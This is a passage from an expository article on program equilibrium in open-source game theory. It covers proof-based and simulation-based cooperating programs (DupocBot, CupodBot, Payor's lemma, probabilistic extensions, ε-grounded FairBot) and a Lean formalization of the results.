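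5. Steps 3 and 4 together give p(k) for all large k.

Step 4 explains why the apparent regress does not use up the budget. The proof never works through a chain of programs reasoning about each other. Its length depends on the number of digits in k, and for a budget of a trillion characters, k has only 40 binary digits.

To apply the theorem to DupocBot, let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. DupocBot's definition guarantees that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, as the theorem requires. So two DupocBots with a large enough budget cooperate and get 2 each. Like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

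The theorem does not specify how large k has to be. Checking every text in alphabetical order also takes time exponential in the length of the proof, which would rule out any practical use. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever the search order. If both programs first check the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But a programmer who wants this speed has to know roughly how the other program is built, so making the search faster makes it less able to handle unfamiliar opponents.

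### Cooperation between different programs

Critch also gives a general condition under which two different programs cooperate. It uses an increasing function G, which raises a program's limit on proof length when the opponent's text is longer. A program with parameter k is G-fair if the proof system can prove that the program cooperates with an opponent whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's text) characters that the opponent cooperates with it.

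If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both their parameters are above some threshold, even if the parameters and everything else in the programs differ. Specifically, G(ℓ) must be greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for texts of length ℓ, where f grows faster than E(c lg k) for every c but slower than k. If E(n) is proportional to n, then f(k) can be the square of lg k, and any G above 6ℓ² works. For an opponent with a text of 1,000 characters, the allowance is then more than 6 million characters. DupocBot with a fixed budget has no such allowance, so Critch adds one for this theorem.

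Critch proves this by applying his bounded theorem to the statement that the two programs cooperate whenever both parameters exceed k. A program's text must include its own parameter, so it is at least about lg k characters long, and an allowance based on that length also grows with k.

G-fair programs only have to reciprocate cooperation that they can verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot therefore rewards opponents for being legible as well as cooperative. It defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too complex for a short proof that it cooperates.

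Critch thinks these results challenge causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. If two DupocBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other, so it seems that either program would do better to print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can collect 3 against DupocBot, since DupocBot would have found no proof of cooperation. As with CliqueBot, the benefit comes from the text that the opponent reads, so causal decision theory has no objection to submitting DupocBot. It is harder to say what a program should do if it chooses its answer by asking what that answer will cause.

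### Programs whose behaviour is easy to misjudge

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other and get 0 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each. This happens even though CupodBot seems the friendlier of the two. It cooperates by default, and it never exploits anyone because it defects only if it has proved that the opponent defects.

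Two such programs with unlimited searches also defect against each other, for the same reason, except that the limited case uses the bounded theorem in place of Löb's. Critch and colleagues apply this result to organisations. If two organisations cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, becoming more open could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues recommend that, before revealing how they work, organisations adopt a policy of cooperating once the other side's cooperation is clear. This is an analogy, since organisations have no equivalent of source code from which anyone could prove what they will do.

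They also consider CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves the conditional "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate. Adding a few characters to a proof that both cooperate turns it into a proof of the conditional, so the bounded theorem applies. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that CIMCIC and PrudentBot cooperate too, at least if their proof searches are unlimited.

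DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that DIMCID instead defects against every program when k is large. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is nearly a proof of the conditional that makes it defect, whoever the opponent is. The bounded theorem then implies that it defects.

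Critch and colleagues list ten open problems:

- Three ask for the result of a match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID.
- Two ask for new programs. One is a PrudentBot with a limited budget. The other is for a game with a third action that is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. It should aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and take the third action only if it can prove neither.
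- Two ask for a way to keep track of proof lengths, first in the logic GL and then in the Haskell program that computes matches between modal agents.
- The remaining three ask for a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer, for the conditions under which a population with DupocBots in it becomes G-fair, and for a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem.

### Swapping the two actions

DupocBot and CupodBot are the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so by symmetry it seems they should take opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would then have to be the one that defects.

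Critch and colleagues conjectured this result but saw a gap in the argument. Swapping the words in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. The proof system might, for example, treat the two actions differently, so that a proof about one program is slightly shorter than the matching proof about the other. With a strict limit of k, one extra character can make a search fail.

Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system, S, in which the swap doesn't change the length of a proof. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action. An extra axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it, and each constant counts as one symbol.

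1. Take any proof in S and swap the two constants throughout. The result is still a proof. The rules of logic treat all constants alike, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic mention neither constant, and S also includes the swapped form of the extra axiom. The length stays the same, so a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the swapped statement does.
2. Now swap the actions in two programs that play each other. Wherever one of the original programs searches for a proof of a statement, its swapped version searches for a proof of the swapped statement. By step 1, both searches succeed or both fail. So swapping the actions in both programs swaps both results.
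3. Let a program play against its own swapped version. Swapping both programs gives the same match with the players' seats exchanged. By step 2, each player's action is then the opposite of what it was, which is possible only if the two programs took opposite actions to begin with.

Step 2 needs care because a statement of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and swapping the constants leaves a number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the constants. The expression identifies a template that the program shares with its swapped version and specifies where each action goes in it.

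DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates at every budget k. With the common table, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, since CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, but neither statement has a proof of at most k symbols, however large k is. The chain of worlds gives the same result if the searches are unlimited. At world 0, FairBot cooperates and the unlimited CupodBot defects. Both searches therefore fail at every higher world, so FairBot defects there and CupodBot cooperates.

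The proof covers only S, while Critch and colleagues asked about any system that meets their efficiency conditions. A system without this exact symmetry would need another argument. The preprint by Duclaux and colleagues is also recent, so other researchers have had little time to examine it.

### Proving that a search failed

The bounded theorem applies to statements that would be true if they had a short enough proof. It helps less when a program cooperates only because its proof search failed, since an opponent like DupocBot then needs a proof that the search failed. That proof may be longer than any the search checked.

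Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that when a search for proofs of at most k symbols fails, the proof system S cannot always prove the resulting action in at most k symbols. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved something false. Because S is sound, no such proof exists, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. Any proof in S that AntiBot defects must therefore be longer than k symbols.

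CupodTrollBot raises the same problem in a match with DupocBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's text is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates, whatever the length limit. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that a search through all texts of up to k symbols found no such proof.

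A person can see that the search fails, because the two texts are different and S proves only true statements. But a proof of this within S cannot assume that S is sound. If S contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. The proof therefore has to rule out short contradictions.

For any particular n, S can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. Nobody seems to know how long the shortest such proof is. Friedman and Pudlák showed that it has at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0, so it could be much shorter or much longer than n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether about n symbols are enough, which they call the bounded consistency problem. They prove that if DupocBot finds its proof against CupodTrollBot, then S can prove in about k symbols that no proof of about k symbols ends in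 a contradiction. If DupocBot finds its proof, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

The difficulty depends on both programs having the same budget. If CupodTrollBot's budget stays fixed, S can prove that CupodTrollBot's search failed, so a DupocBot with a much larger budget would find the proof and cooperate.

Several other matches depend on the same question. Among 12 programs there are 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 and show how the other 9 depend on whether such proofs fit within the length limit. They assume by default that the proofs do not fit, and repeat their computations with the opposite assumption.

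The remaining open problems are only partly solved. DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other, since DIMCID always defects. CupodBot against CIMCIC still has three possible results, depending on two proof searches that each run into the bounded consistency problem.

They also say, correctly, that a PrudentBot with a limited budget exists, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with its own copy. Their version uses S, with a budget of k symbols, for both of PrudentBot's tests. If the opponent also searches for proofs, the DefectBot test still requires a proof that a search failed, which the unlimited PrudentBot gets from PA+1. If the proofs don't fit within the budget, the limited PrudentBot gets 0 in both matches and loses the original's main attraction. A natural next step would be to try a larger budget for the DefectBot test.

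### Checking the proofs by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the mistake about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. They believe it is the first such treatment of programs with limited proof searches. An earlier Lean library, by A. M. Berns, covers modal agents with unlimited searches.

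The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers chose the definitions and the statements to prove, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step, so readers don't have to trust the agents' reasoning. They still have to trust Lean and the logic library that the code builds on, and check that the definitions mean what they should. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the number of definitions to check to ten.

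The largest part, about 96,000 lines, proves a bound on E(n), the length needed to prove that a proof of length n exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, which applies E only to proofs no longer than some power of lg k, because any power of lg k eventually falls below k. However, the 16th power of lg k stays above k until k reaches roughly 10³², even if all constants are ignored. Two DupocBots may well cooperate at a much smaller k, but the proof gives no usable figure.

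Lean checks proofs about what the programs would do if they ran. It does not run the searches themselves, which would take far too long. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots can find their proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but this is still an open problem.

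## Cooperation from probabilistic beliefs and from Payor's lemma

Few agents can prove what another agent will do, but many can estimate the probabilities. The proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy relies on Löb's theorem, which holds for proofs but not for degrees of belief. A newer result, James Payor's lemma, can be used to prove cooperation from weaker assumptions, and some researchers hope it also works for probabilities.

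### Payor's lemma

As before, □x means that PA has a proof of x. By Payor's lemma, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch explains the formula by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates", so □x means the group has verified that it will cooperate. The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that it cooperates if it has verified that it will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

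The proof has six lines, each of which PA can prove:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Line 1 has a proof, so a proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, which would give x at once. Payor's stronger assumption makes the theorem unnecessary. His proof doesn't use a self-referring sentence or the rule □P → □□P.

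### Cooperation in a group

Critch published the lemma in a forum post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), and applied it to three agents, A, B and C. Each searches for proofs in its own system, which is PA or an extension of it. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □P now mean that all three systems prove P. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E.

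If all three systems prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate. In symbols, this is □(□E → E) → E, which is the lemma's assumption with E as x. So E is provable and everyone cooperates. The same proof works for any number of agents.

Critch describes this as unexploitable cooperation, but his conditions don't guarantee that, because they are also satisfied by CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its system proves. To be safe, an agent must cooperate only if it finds a proof of □E → E. Suppose A follows this stricter rule, all the systems are PA, and C is DefectBot. Then E is provably false, so □E → E is equivalent to the claim that PA doesn't prove a falsehood. PA can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so A defects. The group can cooperate without Löb's theorem, but its safety depends on Gödel's theorem, which is a special case of Löb's.

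The protection can fail if the two agents' proof systems differ in strength. Suppose A searches for proofs in PA+1 and B searches in PA. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA has no proof of the false statement E. Then □E is false and □E → E is true, so A finds its proof and cooperates with a defector.

For two players, a comment under Critch's post gives a rule whose safety is easier to show. A cooperates exactly when PA proves "if there is a proof that A cooperates, then B cooperates". If A cooperates, PA can check the proof that A found, so PA proves that A cooperates and that this is provable. PA therefore proves that B cooperates, and if PA is sound, B does. Conversely, if PA proves that B cooperates, it also proves the conditional, so A cooperates. A thus cooperates exactly when PA proves that B does, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* also notes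 that the two rules are equivalent.

### Are the proofs three times as efficient?

Critch says the new approach is roughly three times as efficient as the one through Löb's theorem, because it takes about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. The longer count includes a proof of Löb's theorem itself, so the comparison is fair for someone who has to learn or check the whole argument. It is less relevant to a program that already has Löb's theorem as a rule. Suppose each of three FairBots cooperates if it finds a proof that the other two do, and let E be the statement that all three cooperate. A proof of E would give each bot the proof it needs. So □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E immediately.

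Lines are also the wrong unit for programs that limit proof length, because the limit is measured in characters. When a reader asked about limited proofs, Critch offered a rough version of the lemma with short, medium and long proofs, but said he had not worked out the calculations precisely. Another comment proposes a program that tries longer and longer proofs up to a limit, and claims without a full proof that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough. The threefold reduction is therefore in lines, with no limit on proof length, and none of these posts shows that it makes a bounded search three times faster.

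*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the approaches by assuming that the agents defect and following the chain of worlds until a contradiction appears. This takes two worlds with Payor's rule and four with FairBot's usual rule. The author finds the two-world chain more natural because it corresponds to imagining an opponent who imagines you. This makes Payor's proof easier to understand, but the agents behave the same way under both rules.

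### Logical induction

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs must assign them to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will do. Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem probability 1, even those nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) instead models a reasoner who learns mathematics gradually.

The model is a market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the share's price can serve as a probability. Each day the market sets new prices, and a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. The traders are all the trading strategies computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its potential losses stay within a fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable method of setting prices that no trader can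 exploit.

Garrabrant and co-authors proved that logical inductors exist. Their method simulates more and more traders, and each day it finds prices at which the traders' combined bets can gain almost nothing. Suppose the market kept pricing an easily listed series of theorems at 0.6. A trader could buy a share in each and gain 0.4 every time, so the prices must approach 1, and they can do so long before the theorem prover reaches those theorems. The method is far too slow to use, but it shows that a computer can have sensible beliefs about facts it hasn't yet worked out.

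Accurate beliefs alone don't produce cooperation, since defecting gives Row a higher payoff whatever Row expects Column to do. As with FairBot, cooperation requires a rule that makes Row's action depend on Row's beliefs about Column.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for beliefs

The obvious replacement for "provable" is "more probable than some threshold". Let Bel(x) mean that x has a probability above c, for a fixed c between 0 and 1. A probabilistic FairBot could then cooperate if it gives its opponent's cooperation a probability above, say, 0.9.

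When two such programs meet, two sets of beliefs are consistent: both are sure of cooperation and cooperate, or both are sure of defection and defect. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection for programs that rely on proofs, but it has no counterpart for probabilistic beliefs.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) explains why Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic beliefs. One form of the theorem is □(□x → x) → □x, which means that if PA proves that x is true if provable, then PA proves x. Beliefs don't work like this, because someone can trust their own judgement about x while thinking x unlikely. For example, suppose x is "this die will land on six", and believing x means giving it a probability above c = 0.9. You know that you don't believe x, so you are certain that "if I believe x, then x" is true, but you still give x a probability of only 1/6.

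The proof of Löb's theorem also fails where it uses the rule that if a → b and a are both provable, so is b. With a threshold of 0.9, suppose a → b and a each have a probability above 0.9. Either could be false with a probability of up to 0.1, so b is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8. In general, a threshold of c only guarantees b a probability above 2c − 1, and repeated use of the rule lowers this bound further.

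### A probabilistic version of Payor's lemma

Payor's proof uses that rule only in line 2, where the implication is a tautology. Demski noticed in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that this case causes no loss. He assumes a formal system that can state its own probabilities and has two properties:

- If the system proves a, it proves that a has probability 1.
- If the system proves a → b, it proves that b is at least as probable as a.

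From these he proves that if the system proves Bel(Bel(x) → x) → x, it proves x. Since x implies Bel(x) → x, the second property makes Bel(x) → x at least as probable as x. So if the probability of x is above the threshold, the probability of Bel(x) → x is too, which gives line 2. The first property gives line 5, and the other lines stay the same.

Suppose each agent in a group cooperates if it believes Bel(E) → E. Suppose also that all the agents expect defection and know that they do. Bel(E) is then false, so Bel(E) → E is true. The agents are certain of this, so their rule makes them cooperate. Expecting defection is therefore not self-fulfilling for these agents, although it was for the probabilistic FairBots.

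But the same reasoning makes the rule unsafe. Demski suggests adding the natural axiom that if the system proves a statement false, it also proves that the statement has probability 0. If one member of the group is DefectBot, the system proves that E is false, and therefore that E has probability 0 and that Bel(E) is false. Bel(E) → E is then true and has probability 1, so an agent with this rule cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1 in a two-player game. A reader of Critch's post had worried that his agents would cooperate if they could prove that no argument for group cooperation existed. The reply was that Löb's theorem prevents such a proof; probabilistic agents don't have this protection.

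If each agent also had to believe that the others would cooperate before cooperating itself, it would not cooperate with DefectBot. But mutual defection would then be consistent again, because agents who all expected defection would not meet this extra requirement.

Demski proves his lemma, but it is unclear whether its assumptions fit a sensible theory of probability. The two properties are consistent on their own, because a system could satisfy both by giving every statement probability 1. Demski rules this out with the axiom about false statements and adds the usual law for the probability of "a or b". He leaves open whether all four are consistent together, since a system that describes its own probabilities can form paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 0.5". He conjectures that some version of Payor's lemma holds in many theories of this kind, but calls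 his theorem very limited evidence for that.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, claimed that a theory from earlier work by Paul Christiano, already known to be consistent, was suitable. His agents could have different thresholds, and the group would cooperate when the evidence met the highest one. However, his result is best read as a sketch, because the proof wrongly treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable. A commenter gave the counterexample "this sentence has a probability below 1", which Christiano's theory must give probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused and telling readers not to take it literally, though he still stood by some of its intuitions.

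Another comment on Kumar's post extends the idea to unreliable agents. Suppose each of three agents cooperates with a probability above 0.9 once its condition is met. Their chances of failing add up to less than 0.3, so all three cooperate with a probability above 0.7. The argument assumes the same probabilistic rules as the lemma. These are the probabilities the system assigns, so whether the agents actually cooperate that often depends on how accurate they are.

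In 2025, Demski still had no general decision procedure based on the probabilistic lemma. Critch's rule works only in a game where someone has already specified which action counts as cooperating. Demski thinks a probabilistic approach is worth finding because cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile. Whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1, even if both agents are almost certain that the two systems are sound. The LessWrong wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes the probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

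### Treating one game as many

A different approach gives each agent in a one-shot game a history to learn from. An agent that reasons for longer can work out what agents with less time to think would do in the same game, and treat their choices as earlier rounds. Researchers informally call this ordering "logical time". It would allow strategies from repeated games, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, an agent could cooperate if the version of its opponent with slightly less time to think cooperated.

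This is an intuition, and no general theorem shows that such agents cooperate. Repeated games have many equilibria, including one in which both players always defect. If the simplest versions of two agents defect and every later version copies the one before, more thought never leads to cooperation. Learning to predict accurately doesn't help, because the agents would correctly predict defection.

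Agents that use logical induction but consider only their payoff in the current game do even worse. An informal argument suggests that they end up close to a correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may depend on shared signals but no player gains by deviating from the action their signal recommends. Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the game's only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

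The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* considers rules that respond to predictions. One such rule, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher (say, by 0.01) than the one it predicts for its opponent. Two NicerBots can predict each other accurately only if both always cooperate, since otherwise each would have to be more cooperative than the other. But NicerBot isn't a best response to itself. If Row cooperates with probability 0.99, Column's NicerBot still always cooperates, and Row gets 3 − 0.99 = 2.01 instead of 2.

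The post's own proposal, ProbabilisticFairBot, receives a single random prediction, which is "cooperate" exactly as often as the opponent cooperates. It copies the prediction, so it never cooperates more often than its opponent. When two copies play each other, the predictions would be accurate for any shared probability of cooperation. To choose one, the post has the program cooperate in the imaginary case where it receives no prediction. The other copy predicts this and cooperates, the first copy predicts that and cooperates too, and so on, so both always cooperate. If the default were to defect, the same procedure would lead to mutual defection.

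The post also describes a version of PrudentBot that cooperates with itself and exploits CooperateBot. The post presents all this as a sketch and leaves the connection to logical induction open. A commenter objects that real agents have no device that supplies accurate predictions, so they would have to produce their own. An opponent might also copy predictions in the finite calculations and then defect in the real game. To guard against this, each agent would need a proof that the other follows the scheme, probably through Löb's theorem. The commenter points out that the agents could use the same kind of proof to cooperate directly.

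## Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

A program that can read its opponent's text doesn't need an outside device to supply predictions, because it can run the text itself. The obstacle is the regress in which each program waits for its simulation of the other to finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids it by giving each program a small chance of acting without simulating anything. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, uses a small number ε (epsilon), such as 0.01:

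1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate how the opponent plays against ε-grounded FairBot, and copy its action.

The program needs no logic, and the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements it as a five-line Python class.

### Why the simulations stop

When two copies play each other, each usually simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But every program in the chain has an independent chance ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The chain contains at least n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain stops with probability 1, although its length has no fixed limit. Summing these probabilities over all n ≥ 1 gives the average number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε = 0.01.

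The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and the copying continues up to the real program. The two real programs run separate chains, usually of different lengths, but both programs cooperate. The players can choose different values of ε, and one can even set it to 0, because the other program's chance of stopping is enough to end both chains.

### Why it pays to cooperate

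Suppose the opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability p. The simulated opponent uses fresh random numbers, so it also cooperates with probability p. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the common table, this cooperation is worth 3 to the opponent, whose own cooperation costs it 1. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

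If ε is below 2/3, this rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. At exactly 2/3, it gets 2 whatever it does. Above 2/3, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that a defector gets more than 2, such as 2.4 at ε = 0.8. Two copies therefore form a program equilibrium when ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility gives the same bound for a table with every payoff 1 higher.

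Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **0.1** | 9 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **0.01** | 99 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **0.001** | 999 | −0.001 | 0.003 |

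### Repeated games inside a single game

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, in which tit-for-tat cooperates, and each program above it copies what its opponent did one round earlier. He extends this to other two-player games by turning strategies for a repeated game into programs for a game played once. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can outscore the player using them.

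The method works only for strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last action. It can't reproduce grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, because grim trigger depends on every earlier round. It also can't reproduce a strategy that depends on the player's own last action as well as the opponent's.

Like tit-for-tat, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3. Oesterheld answered in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a strategic player might submit CooperateBot on purpose. Such a player could pick at random from a list in which the first program is CooperateBot and each later program cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with the program before it. An opponent who defects against any program on the list gains 1, but the next program then defects in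 return, and the opponent loses 3. If the player picks the first program with probability ε, the next with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on, cooperating with all of them is a best reply when 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which again means that ε is at most 2/3.

This is a reason to hesitate before exploiting CooperateBot when the other player knows the theory, but a weak one when many entrants don't. Oesterheld himself says that in a tournament one should mostly try to exploit such programs. Recognising them is harder, because a program would need to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, and it is unclear what this means when the program's own text already fixes what it does.

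### More than two players

In a game with three players, a program would naturally simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for small ε the expected number of simulations grows at each level. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, the whole process halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for ε = 0.01.

Simulating one of the others at random avoids this, and it works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a player can punish everyone by defecting. It fails if the punishment has to target a particular player. If Row sees Column defect in a simulation, Row can't tell whether Column defected first or was punishing the third player for an earlier defection.

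Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input.

1. The program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, itself included, on shortened copies of its list. It removes the first T numbers for the earliest round, one fewer for the next round, and so on, until it removes only one.
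4. It looks at these T rounds of simulated play and chooses its action.

The simulated programs all reach the same number below ε, so they stop together and the tree is at most T levels deep. The program also gets a full history of play, so it can use strategies like grim trigger. The number of simulations still grows so fast with T that the average running time is infinite for small ε, even though every run finishes. But most of the simulations are duplicates, and if the program stores and reuses their results, the average time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategy itself is quick to compute.

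If all players receive the same random list, their programs simulate the same repeated game, and the only uncertainty is which round is the real one. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. If the players could reach a given set of average payoffs with a shared coin, and those payoffs give every player more than their minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of these programs produces them. The players also have to use the same ε. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

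### What goes wrong without shared random numbers

Without a shared list, each program has to run its simulations on a private list. Column's move in Row's simulation may then differ from Column's actual move, and from Column's move in a third player's simulation.

Cooper and colleagues show the consequences in a game of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

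- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If someone defects and fewer than two pirates hire lawyers, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two in numerical order get the 14.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

A single lawyer with no defector to pursue simply costs the pirate who hired them 1 piece.

With shared random numbers, the programs can sustain universal cooperation, because when one pirate defects in the simulations, the other two both see it and can both hire lawyers. With private lists of random numbers, pirate 1 can get away with defecting. Suppose her program defects with probability 3/4, based on a number far enough down the list that the shortened copies all contain it. In any one pirate's simulations, she then defects in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 each see her defect with probability 3/4,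 independently of each other and of what she really does.

Suppose each pirate who catches her hires a lawyer. Both pirates do so with probability 9/16, in which case she gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she really defects and 10 if she doesn't, an average of 13. Her expected payoff is therefore 10.75. Now suppose each pirate who catches her defects instead. She still gets 14 whenever she defects, because she comes first in numerical order. When she cooperates, she gets 10 if neither pirate has caught her and nothing otherwise. Her expected payoff is then about 10.66. Both payoffs are higher than the 10 she would get by always cooperating, and mixing the two punishments works no better.

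Programs that simulate in other ways can sometimes do better. In another of their examples, a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a recipient, which doubles it to $6. The recipient can keep everything or return $4. Independent grounded programs can't sustain an equilibrium in which the sender sends and the recipient returns $4. But suppose the recipient submits a program that always returns $4, and the sender's program simulates it twice, using independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it returned $4 both times. If the recipient switches to a program that keeps everything with probability g, the recipient's expected payoff is

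(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never above 2. With one simulation it would be (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which is above 2 for any g between 0 and 1/2. The second simulation therefore makes cheating unprofitable. It is affordable because the recipient's program simulates nobody, so there is no chain.

Even this extra freedom doesn't help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other programs' texts only to run them, except those that punish by never halting. They define a program's time step as the greatest depth of its tree of simulations. If a pirate defects only at time step t or later, another pirate can detect this only from time step t + 1.

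Suppose pirate 1 defects from time step t onwards, where t is the latest step she reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter her, pirate 2 must catch her with probability at least 3/4, so he must reach step t + 1 with at least that probability. But then he could defect from t + 1 onwards, and to deter him pirate 1 must reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. So without shared random numbers, no programs of this kind sustain universal cooperation, although Tennenholtz's theorem allows it for programs that compare texts.

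The Prisoner's Dilemma with the common table doesn't have this problem. Each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does, so it doesn't matter whether the punishment coincides with the actual defection. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, independent grounded programs can sustain any payoffs above each player's minimax payoff that the players can reach by randomising independently. They leave open exactly which outcomes simulating programs can sustain in other games.

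### Simulation compared with proof

In the 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. Let A be the statement that the proof-based program cooperates, and B the statement that the simulating program cooperates. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove B (written □B), so □B → A. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so A → B. Together these give □B → B, and B follows by Löb's theorem. The proof-based program therefore finds a proof of B and cooperates, and the simulating program cooperates too.

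The match with CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem, because the conditional that CIMCIC has to prove follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's definition.

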